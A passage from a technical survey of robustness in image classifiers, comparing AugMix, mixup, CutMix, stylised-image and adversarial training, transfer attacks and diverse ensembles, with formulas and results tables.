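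For example, a network with only two classes, cat and dog, might give a picture of a cat a "cat" probability of 0.8 on the original, 0.7 on one altered version and 0.3 on the other. The mean is 0.6, the three KL terms are 0.092, 0.022 and 0.184, and JS is about 0.099. If the last prediction were 0.75 instead of 0.3, JS would fall to about 0.004. The correct label appears only in L(p, y), which is 0.22 in both cases. The altered versions affect the loss only through their disagreement with the original and with each other.

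Hendrycks and colleagues found that one altered version per image worked less well than two, and that a third added little.

### Accuracy on ordinary and corrupted images

To test AugMix on unfamiliar kinds of corruption, Hendrycks and colleagues left out of its training edits any that resembled the 15 kinds in the test, which include noise, blur and changes in contrast. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet in several ways. Corruption error is again relative to AlexNet's, and lower is better.

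| Training | Clean accuracy, % | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1 | 80.6 |
| Edits tuned by automatic search (AutoAugment) | 77.2 | 72.7 |
| Stylised and ordinary images | 72.8 | 73.3 |
| AugMix | 77.6 | 68.4 |
| AugMix and stylised images | 74.8 | 64.9 |

AugMix lowered the error for all 15 kinds of damage. The error fell most for changes in contrast, from 79 to 58. Predictions also became steadier in short videos where an image gradually brightens, tilts or moves. The rate at which the predicted label changed between neighbouring frames fell from 57.2% to 37.4%, again relative to AlexNet.

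The AugMix network trained for 180 passes through the data, twice the 90 passes of the usual ResNet-50 recipe. Longer training alone probably doesn't explain the network's higher clean accuracy. *mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017) reports that a standard ResNet-50 was no better after 200 passes than after 90.

The standard network here has a corruption error of 80.6, while Geirhos and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 had 76.7 with the same clean accuracy. Corruption errors are therefore hard to compare directly across papers, but the drops from each paper's own baseline are more consistent. Joint training on stylised and ordinary images lowered the error by about seven points in both papers, and AugMix lowered it by 12.

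Hendrycks and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately, using a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. The standard network misclassified 26.9% of corrupted images, and the full method cut this to 11.2%. Training on one random chain of edits per image accounted for most of that gain, cutting the error to 17.0% on its own. Adding the consistency loss to the single chain cut it to 14.7%, while blending without the consistency loss gave 13.1%.

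DeepAugment, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), varies the training images by passing each one through a network built to compress or enlarge pictures, after randomly distorting that network's weights. A ResNet-50 trained on the resulting images had a clean accuracy of 76.7% and a corruption error of 60.4. Adding AugMix lowered the corruption error to 53.6, more than 23 points below the paper's baseline, and the clean accuracy to 75.8%.

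### Mixup and CutMix

AugMix blends versions of a single image, so the label stays the same. Mixup blends two training images, x_A and x_B, and their labels in the same proportion:

x̃ = λ · x_A + (1 − λ) · x_B

ỹ = λ · y_A + (1 − λ) · y_B

Mixup trains a network on blends of two images and their labels, where each label is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The trainer draws the blending proportion λ at random for each blend (earlier, λ was the weight of a loss term). If λ is 0.7 and a dog image is blended with a cat image, each pixel is 0.7 times the dog image's value plus 0.3 times the cat image's value, and the network should assign a probability of 0.7 to dog and 0.3 to cat. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues wanted the network's output to change in a straight line between training images, with fewer erratic swings.

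CutMix, which Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, introduced, pastes a rectangle from one image into the other:

x̃ = M ⊙ x_A + (1 − M) ⊙ x_B

Here M is a grid with 0 inside the rectangle and 1 outside it, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The labels combine as in mixup. Each side of the rectangle is √(1 − λ) times the corresponding side of the image, so the rectangle covers a fraction 1 − λ of the image. If λ is 0.75, the patch has half the image's width and height, covers a quarter of its area and contributes a quarter of the label. Yun and colleagues argue that mixup's see-through blends look unnatural and make it unclear which cues the network should use, while a pasted patch leaves each part of the picture looking natural.

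Mixup and CutMix both raise clean accuracy on ImageNet if training lasts long enough. After 90 passes through the training data, ResNet-50 reached 76.5% with standard training and 76.7% with mixup. After 200 passes, it reached 76.4% with standard training and 77.9% with mixup. In a comparison with 300 passes, Yun and colleagues obtained 76.3% with standard training, 77.4% with mixup and 78.6% with CutMix. These three figures are the best accuracies each network reached at any point during training.

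Higher clean accuracy does not always come with higher accuracy on corrupted images. The next table, calculated from the error rates that Hendrycks and colleagues report, gives averages over four architectures on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Mixup | 94.8 | 76.5 |
| CutMix | 95.0 | 69.7 |
| AugMix | 94.9 | 87.5 |
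| Adversarial training | 82.7 | 72.8 |

CutMix has the highest clean accuracy but the lowest accuracy on corrupted images. However, Yun and colleagues report that CutMix improved robustness to corruption in their tests, so its effect may depend on the network and the type of corruption. Adding mixup to AugMix raised the wide ResNet's error on corrupted images from 11.2% to 13.3%.

Mixup is a training method, but Wang, He and colleagues also tried it in an attack computed on Inception v3. White-box success fell from 100.0% to 71.8%, while success on Inception v4 rose only from 43.6% to 44.2%. Their Admix attack therefore adds just a small portion of another image to the input and keeps the original label.

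### Random damage and chosen perturbations

AugMix trains a network to give consistent predictions on the altered images it samples, whereas an attacker searches for the perturbation that does the most harm. In the linear approximation of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, an attacker who changes every pixel value by ε, choosing the sign of each change, can shift a class score by ε · Σ |gᵢ|, where gᵢ is the score's gradient with respect to pixel value i. If the signs are random, the typical shift is only about ε · √(Σ gᵢ²).

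If all the gᵢ have the same size, the attacker's effect is √n times the typical effect of random noise, where n is the number of pixel values. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √n is about 388. A safety margin of three times the noise's typical effect would protect the label from nearly all random noise at this budget, but the attack's effect would be more than a hundred times larger than that margin. Real gradients are uneven and networks are not linear, so the exact factor will differ.

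The consistency loss also uses randomly sampled images, so it doesn't close this gap. If the trainer instead searched within a small perturbation budget for the version of each image on which the network's prediction differed most from its prediction on the original, this would be a form of adversarial training.

One result gives some reason to expect AugMix to protect against transfer attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues added wave patterns of varying fineness to CIFAR-10 images, one pattern at a time. With some of the fine patterns, the standard network misclassified more than 80% of images, while the AugMix network was far more robust to medium and fine patterns. Liu and colleagues' filtering experiment suggested that perturbations computed on standard surrogates may also work largely through fine detail. But the wave patterns were fixed, and an attacker can adapt fine detail to each image.

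Zhang, Cisse and colleagues report that mixup made networks more robust to adversarial examples and produced smaller gradients at points between training images. With a smaller gradient, a small step from the point where the attacker computes it changes the loss less, but the loss may still be high elsewhere within the perturbation budget. In the training recipe of Liu and colleagues, mixup greatly improved white-box robustness, but only when combined with adversarial training.

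The word "adversarial" can also make it unclear whether a study tested random damage or chosen perturbations. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. None is listed as adversarially trained. The attacks were colour changes, geometric masks, added or altered objects, corruptions and changes of style, and none of them used a surrogate's gradient. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a 3.2-point drop in the average attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in network size with a 13.4-point drop. Because the larger networks usually also had more data, Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together. In that fit, the drop associated with data was about half a point, and the drop associated with size was 12.5 points.

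These results concern distribution robustness, and Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work. They also fine-tuned ResNet-50s on images covered with geometric masks. The networks learned to handle masks with new shapes and angles, but not new colours. Robustness to one kind of change did not fully carry over to another, even though the changes were visible and not optimised to fool the networks.

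### Mixed-image networks as targets

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, tested such networks directly against transfer attacks. Using CIFAR-10, they ran PGD on a standard ResNet-18 to make adversarial images, then tried these on VGG-16 networks trained in different ways. Two of the training methods were Cutout, which blanks out a random region of each training image, and label smoothing, which gives the correct class a target probability slightly below 1 and divides the rest among the other classes. Success rates are in per cent.

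| Training of the VGG-16 target | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 79.5 | 42.4 |
| Cutout | 76.3 | 38.8 |
| Label smoothing | 72.3 | 34.6 |
| Mixup | 69.3 | 37.5 |
| Adversarial training, L2 budget 0.01 | 51.3 | 20.2 |
| Adversarial training, L2 budget 0.05 | 22.5 | 4.8 |

The table of these results omits the attack's budget, but the figures closely match those from the paper's main experiment at an L∞ budget of 8/255. In that experiment, adversarial images made with the same kind of surrogate fooled a standard VGG-16 71.4% of the time in untargeted attacks and 32.7% in targeted ones. If the budget is the same, mixup gave almost no protection against untargeted attacks, and CutMix may have made the target easier to fool. The standard target's figures vary by three or four points between surrogates trained with different random seeds, so the mixup result could easily be due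 to chance.

Adversarial training helped far more, even though its perturbation budget was tiny. An L2 change of 0.05, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each pixel value by less than a quarter of 1/255. Training on images with changes this small cut untargeted attack success to less than a third of its level with CutMix.

The experiment tested only one pair of architectures on small images, so its evidence is weak. It did not include AugMix, but some attack papers run targeted attacks against an AugMix-trained ResNet-50.

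Dissimilar gradients also don't necessarily protect a target. The average cosine similarity between the gradients of a standard ResNet-18 and a standard VGG-16 was 0.141. It was only 0.038 for a mixup-trained VGG-16 and 0.014 for a label-smoothed one, yet the attack fooled both about as often as a standard target. An adversarially trained VGG-16 had a similarity of 0.131 and was harder to fool. Similarity at the original image doesn't measure how far the image must move before the label changes, and adversarial training probably works mainly by increasing that distance.

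### Mixed-image networks as surrogates

Mixed-image training has a much clearer effect when the attacker uses it for the surrogate. Zhang, Hu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 surrogates on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned ResNet-50 surrogates on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They varied the share of training images that they mixed and, for label smoothing, the probability taken from the correct class. The table gives each surrogate's clean accuracy and its untargeted success rate against a standard VGG-16, in per cent:

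| Surrogate's training | Clean, CIFAR-10 | Success at 8/255 | Clean, ImageNette | Success at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.40 | 71.4 | 96.74 | 61.7 |
| Mixup, 10% of images | 95.04 | 49.1 | 97.10 | 43.9 |
| Mixup, 90% | 96.13 | 27.6 | 97.58 | 29.3 |
| CutMix, 10% | 95.45 | 37.6 | 97.10 | 35.8 |
| CutMix, 90% | 95.93 | 15.7 | 97.73 | 19.3 |
| Label smoothing, 0.1 | 94.84 | 44.8 | 97.48 | 27.6 |
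| Label smoothing, 0.5 | 94.35 | 46.8 | 98.04 | 20.0 |

Attacks from every augmented surrogate transferred worse than attacks from the standard one, though mild cutout made almost no difference. Almost all the augmented surrogates were also more accurate than the standard one. An attacker who chooses a public network for its high clean accuracy may therefore get a poor surrogate, and a test that uses such a surrogate can make its targets look safer than they are.

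Zhang, Hu and colleagues explain the results through two properties of the surrogate. Gradient similarity is the cosine similarity described above. Smoothness is how little the gradient changes as the image moves, which matters because the attacker needs the gradient to remain a good guide over the whole budget. They prove a lower bound on the chance of a successful transfer, which has roughly the form

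P(success) ≥ C − k · √(1 − S)

Here S is the lowest similarity between the surrogate's and the target's gradients over all images. C and k are positive and depend on the budget and on the accuracy and smoothness of both networks. The bound rises when the gradients are more alike and when the surrogate is smoother.

In experiments by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, mixup and CutMix reduced gradient similarity and mostly made the CIFAR-10 networks less smooth. Label smoothing made networks smoother but also reduced similarity, and still gave worse surrogates. Cutout, which doesn't change the labels, reduced similarity least. They concluded that training on a different distribution of images makes the surrogate's gradients less similar to those of other networks, especially when the labels change too. Together, similarity and smoothness accounted for 77% to 92% of the variation in success rates on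 CIFAR-10, while clean accuracy correlated only weakly with success. Smoothness mattered more at larger budgets.

The choice of attack affects the size of the penalty, however. These are success rates at 16/255 against the standard VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Surrogate's training | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.6 | 81.0 |
| Mixup, 90% | 49.1 | 60.5 |
| CutMix, 90% | 28.6 | 41.5 |
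| Label smoothing, 0.1 | 63.0 | 76.9 |

Adversarial examples made with AutoAttack transfer nearly as well from the label-smoothed surrogate as from the standard one. Much of the label-smoothed surrogate's weakness under PGD may therefore come from how PGD maximizes that network's loss, rather than from the surrogate using features the target lacks. Mixup and CutMix surrogates are still clearly worse than the standard one under both attacks.

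Transfer attacks succeeded less often when the surrogate was trained with the same method as the target. Against a mixup-trained VGG-16, attacks from a mixup-trained ResNet-18 succeeded on 54.4% of images, compared with 69.3% for attacks from a standard ResNet-18. For CutMix, the figures were 54.6% and 79.5%. The mixup surrogate's gradients were much more similar to the target's than the standard surrogate's were (0.160 compared with 0.038), so gradient similarity can't explain its lower success rate, but its lack of smoothness may.

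Zhang, Hu and colleagues suspect that augmentation also helps explain why vision transformers often make poor surrogates. They compared two ViT-B/16 models. The first used mixup and RandAugment in its final training. The second used neither and was trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method for finding weights where the loss stays low under small changes to them. Plain PGD at 16/255 fooled DenseNet-121 on 37.6% of images when the first model was the surrogate and 69.9% when the second was, although the second had lower clean accuracy. But the first model was also pretrained on a larger dataset, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation.

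Attacks from surrogates trained with mixup or CutMix also succeeded less often on commercial image-recognition services. At 16/255, untargeted attacks from the standard ImageNette surrogate succeeded on 53.8% of images on Baidu's service and 52.2% on Alibaba's. The rates were 39.6% and 33.8% with mixup, and 35.0% and 29.2% with CutMix. On Amazon's service, the rate was only 13.4% with the standard surrogate and 10.8% with either mixup or CutMix. An earlier study by Mao and colleagues had found no strong link between augmentation and transfer to such services. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used that study's code for their tests and reached the opposite conclusion.

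## One attack against ResNet-50s trained in different ways

Most tests so far compare one kind of robust network with a standard one, and the attack differs from test to test. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2021) used a single attack against ResNet-50s trained on stylised images, with AugMix or by multi-step adversarial training. The attack was targeted, so the networks' ordinary errors hardly ever counted as successes. Adversarial training gave by far the most protection, even when the perturbations used in training were tiny.

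### How the attack works

Iterative attacks compute a separate perturbation for each image. Naseer and colleagues instead trained generators, which are networks that take any image and return an altered version in a single pass. Each generator serves one target class. To train one for "goose", they used 50,000 ImageNet photographs of all kinds and 1,300 photographs of geese, and repeated these steps:

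1. Pass a batch of ordinary photographs through the generator, along with randomly rotated, cropped or recoloured copies.
2. Blur the results slightly and clip every pixel value to within ε of the original.
3. Run the altered images and a batch of goose photographs through the surrogate, whose weights stay fixed.
4. Change the generator's weights to make the surrogate's outputs for the two batches more alike.

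The main term of the generator's loss is

KL[P′‖Q] + KL[Q‖P′]

P′ stands for the surrogate's class probabilities on the altered images and Q for those on the goose photographs. KL is the same measure of difference as in the AugMix loss, taken in both directions because it isn't symmetric. A second term makes the same comparison for the randomly changed copies. A third compares how similar the altered images are to one another with how similar the goose photographs are to one another.

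An ordinary targeted attack pushes the surrogate towards full confidence in "goose". This generator is trained to reproduce the surrogate's whole output on images of real geese, including any probability it gives to other birds. Naseer and colleagues argue that class boundaries differ between networks, so a perturbation fitted to one network's boundaries transfers badly. With a standard ResNet-50 as the surrogate, their attack succeeded on 78% to 82% of images against four standard networks of other architectures. An iterative attack with random resizing succeeded on 9% to 15%.

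### Ten target classes and seven networks

The ten target classes included goose, hippopotamus, fire truck and street sign. For each one, Naseer and colleagues attacked all 49,950 ImageNet validation images from the other 999 classes, and they averaged the success rates over the ten classes. They computed the attack either on one standard ResNet-50 or on four standard ResNets of different depths. The table gives clean accuracy and targeted success rates in per cent:

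| Training of the ResNet-50 target | Clean accuracy | 16/255, one surrogate | 16/255, four surrogates | 32/255, one surrogate | 32/255, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIN-IN | 74.6 | 87.4 | 93.0 | 91.3 | 94.2 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 73.1 | 88.8 | 78.7 | 90.0 |
| Adversarial, L2 0.1 | 74.8 | 45.4 | 75.0 | 76.0 | 90.4 |
| SIN | 60.2 | 30.2 | 57.8 | 41.5 | 70.7 |
| Adversarial, L∞ 0.5/255 | 73.7 | 4.6 | 14.2 | 46.8 | 70.2 |
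| Adversarial, L2 0.5 | 73.2 | 2.0 | 7.6 | 30.9 | 58.3 |
| Adversarial, L∞ 1/255 | 72.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 16.4 | 34.2 |

The networks with the lowest attack success rates at 16/255 lost little clean accuracy, while SIN lost far more and was still much easier to fool. The choice of target classes doesn't seem to matter much. When Naseer and colleagues repeated the test with 100 randomly chosen target classes, the success rate against SIN was 31.0%.

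### Tiny training budgets against a large attack

The attack's budget of 16/255 is 32 times the smaller L∞ training budget and 16 times the larger. The gap is wider for the L2 networks. In a later measurement, this attack's perturbations had an average L2 size of about 20, which is 200 times the smaller L2 training budget and 40 times the larger. An L2 change of 0.1, spread evenly over the image, moves each pixel value by only about a fifteenth of 1/255, yet training against such changes reduced the attack's success rate to 45.4%.

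Adversarial training at 1/255 does not ensure robustness to perturbations of 16/255, and a white-box attack of that size would almost certainly defeat all seven networks. The low rates therefore have more to do with how poorly the surrogate's patterns suit these targets than with the targets' robustness to perturbations of this size. This agrees with the gradient measurements of Djilani and colleagues, who found that robust targets had more in common with robust surrogates than with standard ones.

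The protection shrinks quickly as the attack budget grows. Doubling the budget to 32/255 raised the attack's success rate tenfold against the network trained at 0.5/255 and almost thirtyfold against the one trained at 1/255. Against SIN, the success rate rose only from 30.2% to 41.5%. At the larger budget, SIN is harder to fool than the network trained at 0.5/255 when the attack uses one surrogate, but with four surrogates the attack succeeds about 70% of the time against both. Which of these two networks is harder to fool therefore depends on the budget.

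Against SIN, using four surrogates instead of one at 16/255 helped the attacker more than doubling the budget did (57.8% compared with 41.5%). Against the network trained at 0.5/255, doubling the budget helped much more (46.8% compared with 14.2%). SIN may be insensitive to many patterns peculiar to a single standard network, so strengthening them achieves little. Light adversarial training may mainly increase the size of the pattern that an attacker needs. Two networks are too few to establish this explanation.

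Failing to produce the attacker's chosen label is also not the same as keeping the right one. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *S4ST*, recorded both outcomes for the same kinds of ResNet-50. Their iterative attack rescales the image, its colours and separate blocks of it at random over 900 steps, with each of 1,000 images assigned its own target label. The middle column below gives the share of images that received that label. The last gives the share of initially correct answers that became wrong, both in per cent, for one ResNet-50 surrogate at 16/255:

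| Target | Chosen label | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| SIN-IN | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| AugMix | 94.9 | 98.8 |
| Adversarial, L2 0.1 | 89.2 | 96.7 |
| SIN | 64.1 | 92.3 |
| Adversarial, L∞ 0.5/255 | 21.2 | 57.5 |
| Adversarial, L2 0.5 | 13.7 | 54.5 |
| Adversarial, L∞ 1/255 | 2.2 | 31.0 |

The attack almost never made the network trained at 1/255 give the chosen label, but it still made it misclassify nearly a third of the images it had classified correctly. For the SIN network, that share was more than nine in ten, so the targeted rate makes this network look far safer than it is.

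### SIN's low accuracy

Part of SIN's apparent resistance to targeted attacks could also come from its poor recognition of ordinary photographs. An attack can make a network classify an image as "goose" only if the network recognises the features of a goose.

SIN's lower clean accuracy probably explains only a small part of the drop in the attack's success rate. Its clean accuracy is about 79% of a standard ResNet-50's. If the success rate fell in the same proportion, it would go from around 80% on a standard network to about 63%, but the measured rate was 30.2%. The estimate is rough because Naseer and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for the ten target classes.

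They also attacked two VGG-16 networks, one standard and one trained on stylised images (SIN), which allows a direct comparison within one architecture. With one ResNet-50 surrogate at 16/255, the average success rate was 78.8% on the standard network and 30.3% on the SIN-trained one. With four surrogates, the rates rose to 89.1% and 53.6%.

The drop in success varied widely between target classes, which the averages don't show. For French bulldog, success fell from about 63% on the standard VGG-16 to 11% on the stylised one. For grey owl it fell from 56.7% to 1.3%, but for goose only from 84.1% to 69.6%. Fire truck also fell steeply, from 91.5% to 15.2%, so the texture of plumage and fur may not fully explain the differences.

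The random changes to the generator's training images made a larger relative difference on the stylised target. Adding them raised average success by about a quarter on the standard VGG-16, from 63.5%, and by 70% on the stylised one, from 17.8%.

### The missing standard ResNet-50

The only standard ResNet-50 that Naseer and colleagues tested was the surrogate itself, on which the attack reached 97.0%. Without an independently trained one, the nearest comparison is with the four standard networks of other architectures, on which the attack reached 78% to 82%. By that comparison, AugMix protects a little (73.1%) and SIN-IN does not protect at all (87.4%).

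SIN-IN's high rate probably comes from its starting weights rather than its training images. SIN-IN began as a standard ResNet-50, and attackers who use ResNet-50 as a surrogate probably start from the same public weights. If so, SIN-IN was trained from the surrogate itself. The results of a weak attack in *S4ST*, with momentum and a small blur but no changes to the input, fit this explanation well. The attack produced the chosen label on 33.7% of images for SIN-IN, compared with 3.4% for AugMix and at most 2.4% for each of seven standard convolutional networks.

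A surrogate from another family gives a fairer test. In *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) attacked both standard and robust ResNet-50s from a standard DenseNet-121, providing the missing control. The table shows success rates, in per cent, for two older attacks from their comparison, at 16/255. SGM is an untargeted attack that gives extra weight to gradients passing through a network's skip connections, and Simple is a targeted attack with 300 steps.

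| ResNet-50 target | SGM, untargeted | Simple, targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.5 | 41.7 |
| SIN-IN | 58.5 | 17.8 |
| AugMix | 53.4 | 10.4 |
| SIN | 43.0 | 2.3 |
| Adversarial, L∞ 0.5/255 | 13.1 | 0.4 |
| Adversarial, L∞ 1/255 | 8.0 | 0.2 |

SIN-IN and AugMix now look considerably more robust than the standard network. Zhu and colleagues mainly used images that all their surrogates, including the standard ResNet-50, classified correctly. The other targets may have misclassified some of these images before the attack, so the untargeted column is more likely to understate their advantage than to exaggerate it.

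Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, found a similar effect with a generator that covers many target classes. It receives a short text description of the desired class, encoded by CLIP. Their targets included the fine-tuned version of SIN-IN, which finished its training on ordinary images and should behave much like a standard ResNet-50. These are success rates at 16/255, averaged over eight target classes, in per cent:

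| Target | Computed on Inception v3 | Computed on ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| SIN-IN, fine-tuned | 52.2 | 84.1 |
| SIN-IN | 40.8 | 79.8 |
| AugMix | 22.9 | 63.8 |
| SIN | 8.9 | 29.8 |
| Standard DenseNet-121 | 63.0 | 85.7 |
| Standard VGG-16 | 52.5 | 63.4 |

When the surrogate was Inception v3, attacks fooled the AugMix network less than half as often as the fine-tuned network. When the surrogate was ResNet-152, which is related to the target, the AugMix network had a smaller advantage over the fine-tuned network and none over VGG-16. AugMix therefore gives some protection against moderately strong attacks from a surrogate with an unrelated architecture. Naseer and colleagues' test was poorly suited to detecting this protection because it used only one surrogate, which had the same architecture as the target.

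### Generators trained against disagreeing surrogates

M3D, the attack introduced in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (Zhao, Chu and colleagues, 2022), also uses a generator, but trains two copies of the surrogate along with it instead of keeping the surrogate fixed. The copies learn to classify ordinary images correctly while disagreeing as much as possible about the altered ones. The generator learns to make both copies give the chosen label and to remove their disagreement. This should prevent it from relying on patterns that depend on the quirks of one network.

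Zhao and colleagues justify the method with a bound on the attack's error on an unseen target:

error on the target ≤ error on the surrogate + largest disagreement between any two good classifiers + a small term

Both errors and the disagreement are measured on the altered images. Most earlier attacks reduce only the first term on the right-hand side of the bound. Two trained copies can only approximate the largest disagreement among all good classifiers, so the bound motivates the attack but does not guarantee that it will succeed.

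Zhao and colleagues report results for M3D on Naseer and colleagues' seven ResNet-50s, with ResNet-50 surrogates and the same budget of 16/255. M3D raised the success rate from 73.1% to 90.1% for AugMix, from 30.2% to 65.4% for SIN and from 45.4% to 67.1% for the network adversarially trained at L2 0.1. They highlight these gains of 17, 35 and 22 points as results for augmented, stylised and adversarially trained networks, but each is the largest gain in its group. The success rate rose by eight points for SIN-IN, only from 4.6% to 7.8% for the network trained at L∞ 0.5/255, and from 0.56% to 0.85% for the one trained at 1/255.

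Most of the gain on SIN comes from the disagreement between the surrogates. A generator trained against one fixed surrogate reached 24.2%. Using two trainable surrogates without the disagreement term raised this to 31.5%, and adding the term raised it to 65.4%. On a standard VGG-19, the same three versions reached 71.3%, 76.9% and 92.4%. Much of SIN's resistance to the earlier generator therefore came from that generator's patterns being fitted too closely to one surrogate, and SIN still responds to many features that standard networks share.

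At 32/255, M3D also broke the tie between SIN and the network trained at L∞ 0.5/255. It succeeded on 81.7% of images against SIN and 65.2% against the L∞-trained network.

### Changing what the surrogate's gradient means

The distribution-relevant attack (DRA) of Zhu and colleagues did far more damage to the lightly adversarially trained networks. It uses ordinary PGD but first retrains the surrogate to make the gradient of its prediction, ∇ₓ log p(y|x), match the gradient of the true density of images in class y. Moving an image against the density gradient makes it less typical of the class, whichever network later classifies it.

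Nobody knows the true density, but a standard manoeuvre, integration by parts, removes it from the squared difference between the two gradients. Apart from a constant, what remains is

average of ‖∇ₓ log p(y|x)‖² + 2 · tr(∇ₓ² log p(y|x))

The second term is the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each pixel value. Reducing both terms keeps the surrogate's gradients small at real images and makes the correct label's log-probability peak there. Zhu and colleagues estimate the second term with one random vector per image because computing it exactly would be far too slow. They add six times this quantity to the usual classification loss and retrain for 20 passes through ImageNet. For ResNet-50, each pass took about eight hours on one processor.

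Against the network adversarially trained at 1/255, DRA at 16/255 with a ResNet-50 surrogate succeeded on 63.2% of images, compared with 5.4% for SGM. Both attacks were untargeted, so these rates aren't comparable with the 0.6% for Naseer and colleagues' targeted attack. The targeted rates were 24.2% for DRA and 1.2% for Naseer and colleagues' attack, even though the latter used four surrogates.

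SGM is also a weak baseline here. In the same comparison, a plain momentum attack reached 17.9% on this network. *S4ST* supports that figure, since its weak momentum attack made the same kind of network lose 19.1% of its correct answers. The figure still looks odd beside the 3% to 4% that momentum reached from the three other surrogates. Measured against momentum instead of SGM, DRA's advantage is about three and a half times rather than twelve.

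Mistakes the network makes without an attack account for little of DRA's 63.2% success rate. Plain PGD had a success rate of 2.9% on the same network, and that figure already includes those mistakes.

Zhu and colleagues' targeted results for the L2 networks are less reliable. The figures they list for Naseer and colleagues' attack under training budgets of 0.05 and 0.1 match the original figures for 0.1 and 0.5. Someone may have copied them into the wrong columns.

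### The attacks under one protocol

*S4ST* is the most useful recent check because it reruns several of these attacks on the same images, with ResNet-50 as the base surrogate, the same ten target classes and a budget of 16/255. Its version of DRA adds momentum, random resizing and a blur. The first row is an average, calculated from the paper's results, over ConvNeXt, Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and Xception. All figures are targeted success rates in per cent.

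| Target | Naseer and colleagues | M3D | S4ST | DRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five standard convolutional networks | 53.6 | 80.7 | 93.3 | 63.2 |
| SIN-IN | 84.1 | 94.6 | 99.5 | 94.3 |
| AugMix | 68.7 | 88.0 | 95.8 | 86.5 |
| SIN | 27.8 | 62.9 | 68.1 | 90.2 |
| Adversarial, L∞ 0.5/255 | 5.4 | 9.2 | 28.3 | 71.8 |
| Adversarial, L2 0.5 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 18.1 | 73.4 |

The results for the two generator attacks are within about five points of the original results on every robust network, which makes the earlier tables more credible. The robust networks rank in the same order under the first three attacks, although S4ST succeeds more often on every robust network.

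DRA, however, does much worse than S4ST on standard networks but two and a half to four times better on the two adversarially trained ones. It fools those two more often than it fools standard networks of other architectures. The adversarially trained networks therefore resisted the other attacks largely because they resist the patterns that ordinary standard surrogates produce. DRA and the generators use images from the targets' own training data, while S4ST uses none beyond those used to train the surrogate.

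Newer tests may not show how well networks trained on stylised or augmented images resist transfer attacks. The five defences in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues include an adversarially trained network, but no network trained on stylised images or with AugMix.

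## Ensembles of classifiers trained to differ

Adversarial training is meant to remove a network's weak points, but it usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Another approach is to train several networks to have different weak points and combine their predictions, by majority vote or by averaging their class probabilities. An image that fools one network should then still get the right label from the ensemble.

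A majority vote helps more when the ensemble's members fail on different images. Suppose a transfer attack fools each of three networks on 20% of images. If the same images fool all three, the majority is also wrong on 20%. If the failures are independent, two or more members fail on 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of images. If no image fools more than one member, the majority is never wrong.

Ordinary ensembles are highly vulnerable to transfer attacks. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trained standard ensembles of three, five and eight small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with adversarial examples made on other standard ensembles. At a perturbation budget of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 8/255), all three ensembles had 0% accuracy. Adding members didn't help because they shared the same weaknesses.

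### Early attempts to make members differ

ADP, which Pang, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2019, rewards ensemble members for distributing probability differently among the wrong labels. Given a picture of a cat, every member should assign the highest probability to "cat", but one might put most of the remainder on "dog" and another on "frog". This is meant to make a perturbation push them towards different wrong labels. GAL, which Kariyappa and Qureshi introduced the same year, instead penalises members whose gradients point in similar directions.

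Later tests found that ADP gave little protection. When Yang and colleagues attacked one member of an ADP ensemble, 60% to 70% of the attacks transferred to another. ADP ensembles of every size had 0% accuracy under attacks transferred from standard ensembles at a perturbation size of 0.03. The eight-member ensemble had slightly higher accuracy under white-box attack (2.5%), which suggests gradient masking. Tramèr, Carlini and others had already found in a 2020 study of adaptive attacks that such ensembles were still highly vulnerable.

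GAL did better against attacks from outside, but in its three-member ensemble more than 80% of attacks transferred between two of the members.

### How DVERGE separates weaknesses

DVERGE builds on the idea of non-robust features. These are patterns that help a network predict the label but mean nothing to a person, and a small perturbation can change them. Networks trained on the same data tend to learn similar non-robust features, which would explain why attacks transfer between them.

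To find the features that member i uses, DVERGE takes a training image x with label y and an unrelated image xₛ with label yₛ. It then searches near xₛ for an image that produces almost the same response as x inside the network:

x′ᵢ = the image z that minimises ‖fᵢˡ(z) − fᵢˡ(x)‖², subject to ‖z − xₛ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here fᵢˡ is the output of layer l in member i. If x shows a cat and xₛ a ship, x′ᵢ still looks like a ship, but member i should classify it as a cat. If member j also classifies it as a cat, the two members share a weakness. Yang and colleagues therefore measure the difference between two members by how badly each predicts "cat" on the other's altered images:

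d(fᵢ, fⱼ) = ½ · average of [ L(fⱼ(x′ᵢ), y) + L(fᵢ(x′ⱼ), y) ]

Training could try to make d as large as possible, but the loss has no upper limit, so the training might never settle. DVERGE instead trains each member to give the correct label, "ship", to the images computed on the other members:

min over fᵢ of the average of Σ L(fᵢ(x′ⱼ), yₛ), summed over all j ≠ i

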